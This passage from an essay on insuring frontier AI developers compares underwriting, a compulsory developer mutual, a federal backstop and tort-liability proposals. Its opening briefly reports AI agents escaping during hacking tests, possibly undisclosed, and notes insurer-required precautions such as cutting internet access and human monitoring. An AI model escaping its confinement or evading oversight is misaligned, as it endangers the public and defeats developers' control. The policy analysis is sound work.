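The underwriter would then have to estimate how close each near miss came to disaster. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 billion of harm, three in a year would imply an expected loss of $3 million across the industry. If the chance was 1 in 100 and there were twelve, the expected loss would be $1.2 billion, 400 times as much. Nuclear engineers can narrow such a range because they know which pumps and valves must fail before a reactor melts down. Nobody has a comparable account of how an escaped AI agent would cause a catastrophe.

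The cases may also be unrepresentative. Developers usually leave safeguards on when they sell a model, so the rate of escapes in tests could exaggerate the danger to the public. But companies may have had escapes they did not notice or disclose.

Even so, an insurer could learn which precautions to require. It could refuse to cover hacking tests unless the developer cut all internet access, or insist that somebody watch the agents and be able to stop them.

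Courts may soon give insurers another reason to care about AI safety. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November over the attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable.

### Compulsory cover through a mutual

Trout thinks insurers could make frontier AI considerably safer, but only if governments intervene. He favours what he calls a narrow, deep mandate, a law requiring the few leading developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The law would leave routine claims to the market, encourage the developers to form a specialised insurer (preferably a mutual), and forbid them to meet the requirement through pure captives.

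Trout's employer sells AI insurance, although it did not fund this research. The company also has close ties to the AI industry. According to Fortune (2025), one founder was an early Anthropic employee and another was METR's chief operating officer.

Trout thinks developers are likely to take too little care to prevent disasters that mostly hurt strangers, because they are racing for customers, their founders tend to be overconfident, and each pays the full cost of safety research that its rivals can copy. A specialised insurer with a few large clients would meet several of the conditions that favour real safety work. The ban on captive insurers would matter in practice because OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered forming them.

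Existing insurers could not supply such a policy. Aon's Kalinich says the industry does not yet have enough capacity for frontier model developers. But the developers have money of their own. If five of them formed a mutual that paid up to $20 billion for an accident and split the bill equally, each would owe up to $4 billion, or about 3% of what Anthropic has on hand. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of 95 American reactors owe at most about $166 million per reactor for an accident.

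With only five members, each would have a strong reason to watch the others. If a precaution at one developer would save the mutual $100 million on average, each member would gain $20 million, compared with about $1 million if 95 members shared the saving. But five members cannot spread risk nearly as well as 95, and their models might share the same flaw if they train them in similar ways. The developer that caused the accident might also go bankrupt, leaving the other four to pay $5 billion each.

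Rivalry among members would also be a problem for a mutual insurer owned by AI developers. Its inspectors would see each member's most valuable secrets, and its board could use a safety rule to delay a competitor's product. Independent engineers and an outside appeal panel would reduce these problems, but a mutual of direct competitors would need these protections more than one owned by power companies.

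Trout discusses the objection that nobody can price the risk. A mutual can manage with a poor estimate, because it can return unused premiums and ask for more after a loss. That solves the problem of setting the average price, but the mutual must still decide how much to charge each member. It would have to rely on engineering rating, which would require inspectors who know which safeguards work.

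Another objection is that governments might regulate less once insurance was in place, as probably happened with British boilers.

### A federal backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers, but put it into effect only when there is enough data to design it. Developers and their insurers would pay first, then the industry as a whole, and then the government. Trout and colleagues sketch a similar arrangement, with roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions.

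The order of payment matters because it keeps the industry's own money at risk. Trout and colleagues warn that the American terrorism programme works as a subsidy in practice and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether the NotPetya attack counted as an act of war.

If a government backstop has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $50 billion, it costs taxpayers an average of $500 million a year, including the years when it pays nothing. CSIS says a backstop would cost nothing if it never paid, but that is true only in hindsight. The backstop's effect on safety would depend mainly on whether Congress also capped developers' liability. A $20 billion cap would spare a company like Anthropic from losing most of its money in an accident with damages above that amount.

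CSIS is also less sure than it sounds that reactors are a good precedent. It points out that a nuclear accident happens at one known site under one regulator, while a faulty AI model could harm thousands of businesses in different industries. Officials would have to decide which losses the model caused before anyone could draw on the fund.

### Liability for harm that nobody could pay for

A mandate to buy liability insurance achieves little if victims cannot win in court. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) starts from this problem and proposes strict liability for some harm from advanced AI, and extra damages when a developer causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe.

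Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, more than any company could pay. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. Suppose the system also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a smaller accident with the same cause. If a court adds $10 billion to the damages for each smaller accident, the developer will pay an average of $1 billion a year for the risk of the larger one, while it still has the money to pay.

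This rule would give developers a financial reason to prevent near misses, but the court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from the same thin evidence that underwriters have. If the true chance was 1 in 100,000, the right addition to damages would be $100 million. The rule would also apply only to accidents that hurt someone who could sue, and it would give developers more reason to hide the rest.

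Weil would rather have developers checked by insurers than by verifiers who risk none of their own money. A verifier that misses a fault may lose its licence, while an insurer would have to pay the claim.

### The case against relying on insurers

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will make AI safer, and draw on the history of cyber insurance to explain why in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). According to CSIS's summary of their argument, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for few precautions, enforced their requirements inconsistently, and paid the ransoms hackers demanded.

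AI insurers face several of the same obstacles, including criminals who adapt to defences and rivals who can win customers by asking fewer questions.

The comparison with cyber insurance fits AIUC, Armilla and their competitors better than it fits Trout's proposal. Cyber insurers have many customers, modest policies and many rivals. A compulsory mutual with five members would have none of these, and a developer could not leave it for a more lenient insurer. But its members would own it and might agree to be lenient with one another. There is no evidence from cyber insurance on whether such a mutual would be strict or lenient, because that market had no insurer of this kind.

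### Disagreements about facts and about policy

The main factual dispute is over why cyber insurers did so little to improve security. CSIS blames a lack of shared data, common standards and reliable inspections, and expects AI insurers to do better if governments help provide these. Schwarcz and Wolff put more weight on how the insurers competed, which better data would not necessarily change. Workers' compensation offers some support for their view. California's insurers had pooled claims data but barely used small firms' records unless the state's formula required it. However, those records are poor guides to safety, so this evidence is not decisive.

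Scholars also disagree about whether AI is becoming hard to insure. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about this will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already cover some AI claims and a separate market will grow as it did for cyber attacks. The new products from AIUC and CFC support their argument for ordinary losses, but policies of $50 million do not yet show that the market will cover catastrophes.

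Nearly everyone supports collecting incident data. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require it in a standard form. CSIS wants the same for severe incidents, and Trout and colleagues also support mandatory reporting of them.

The policy disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Trout would require developers to buy insurance from an outside insurer, while most of CSIS's proposals are meant to help a voluntary market grow. Weil wants developers to face the cost of catastrophes too large for them to pay for, while CSIS would have taxpayers bear the largest losses.

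CSIS and Trout also want insurance for different reasons. CSIS worries mainly that American businesses will adopt AI too slowly without it, and judges a policy partly by whether it speeds adoption. Trout asks whether insurance reduces harm. An insurer that made a developer postpone a profitable but poorly tested model would succeed by Trout's measure but, at least in the short run, fail by CSIS's adoption measure.
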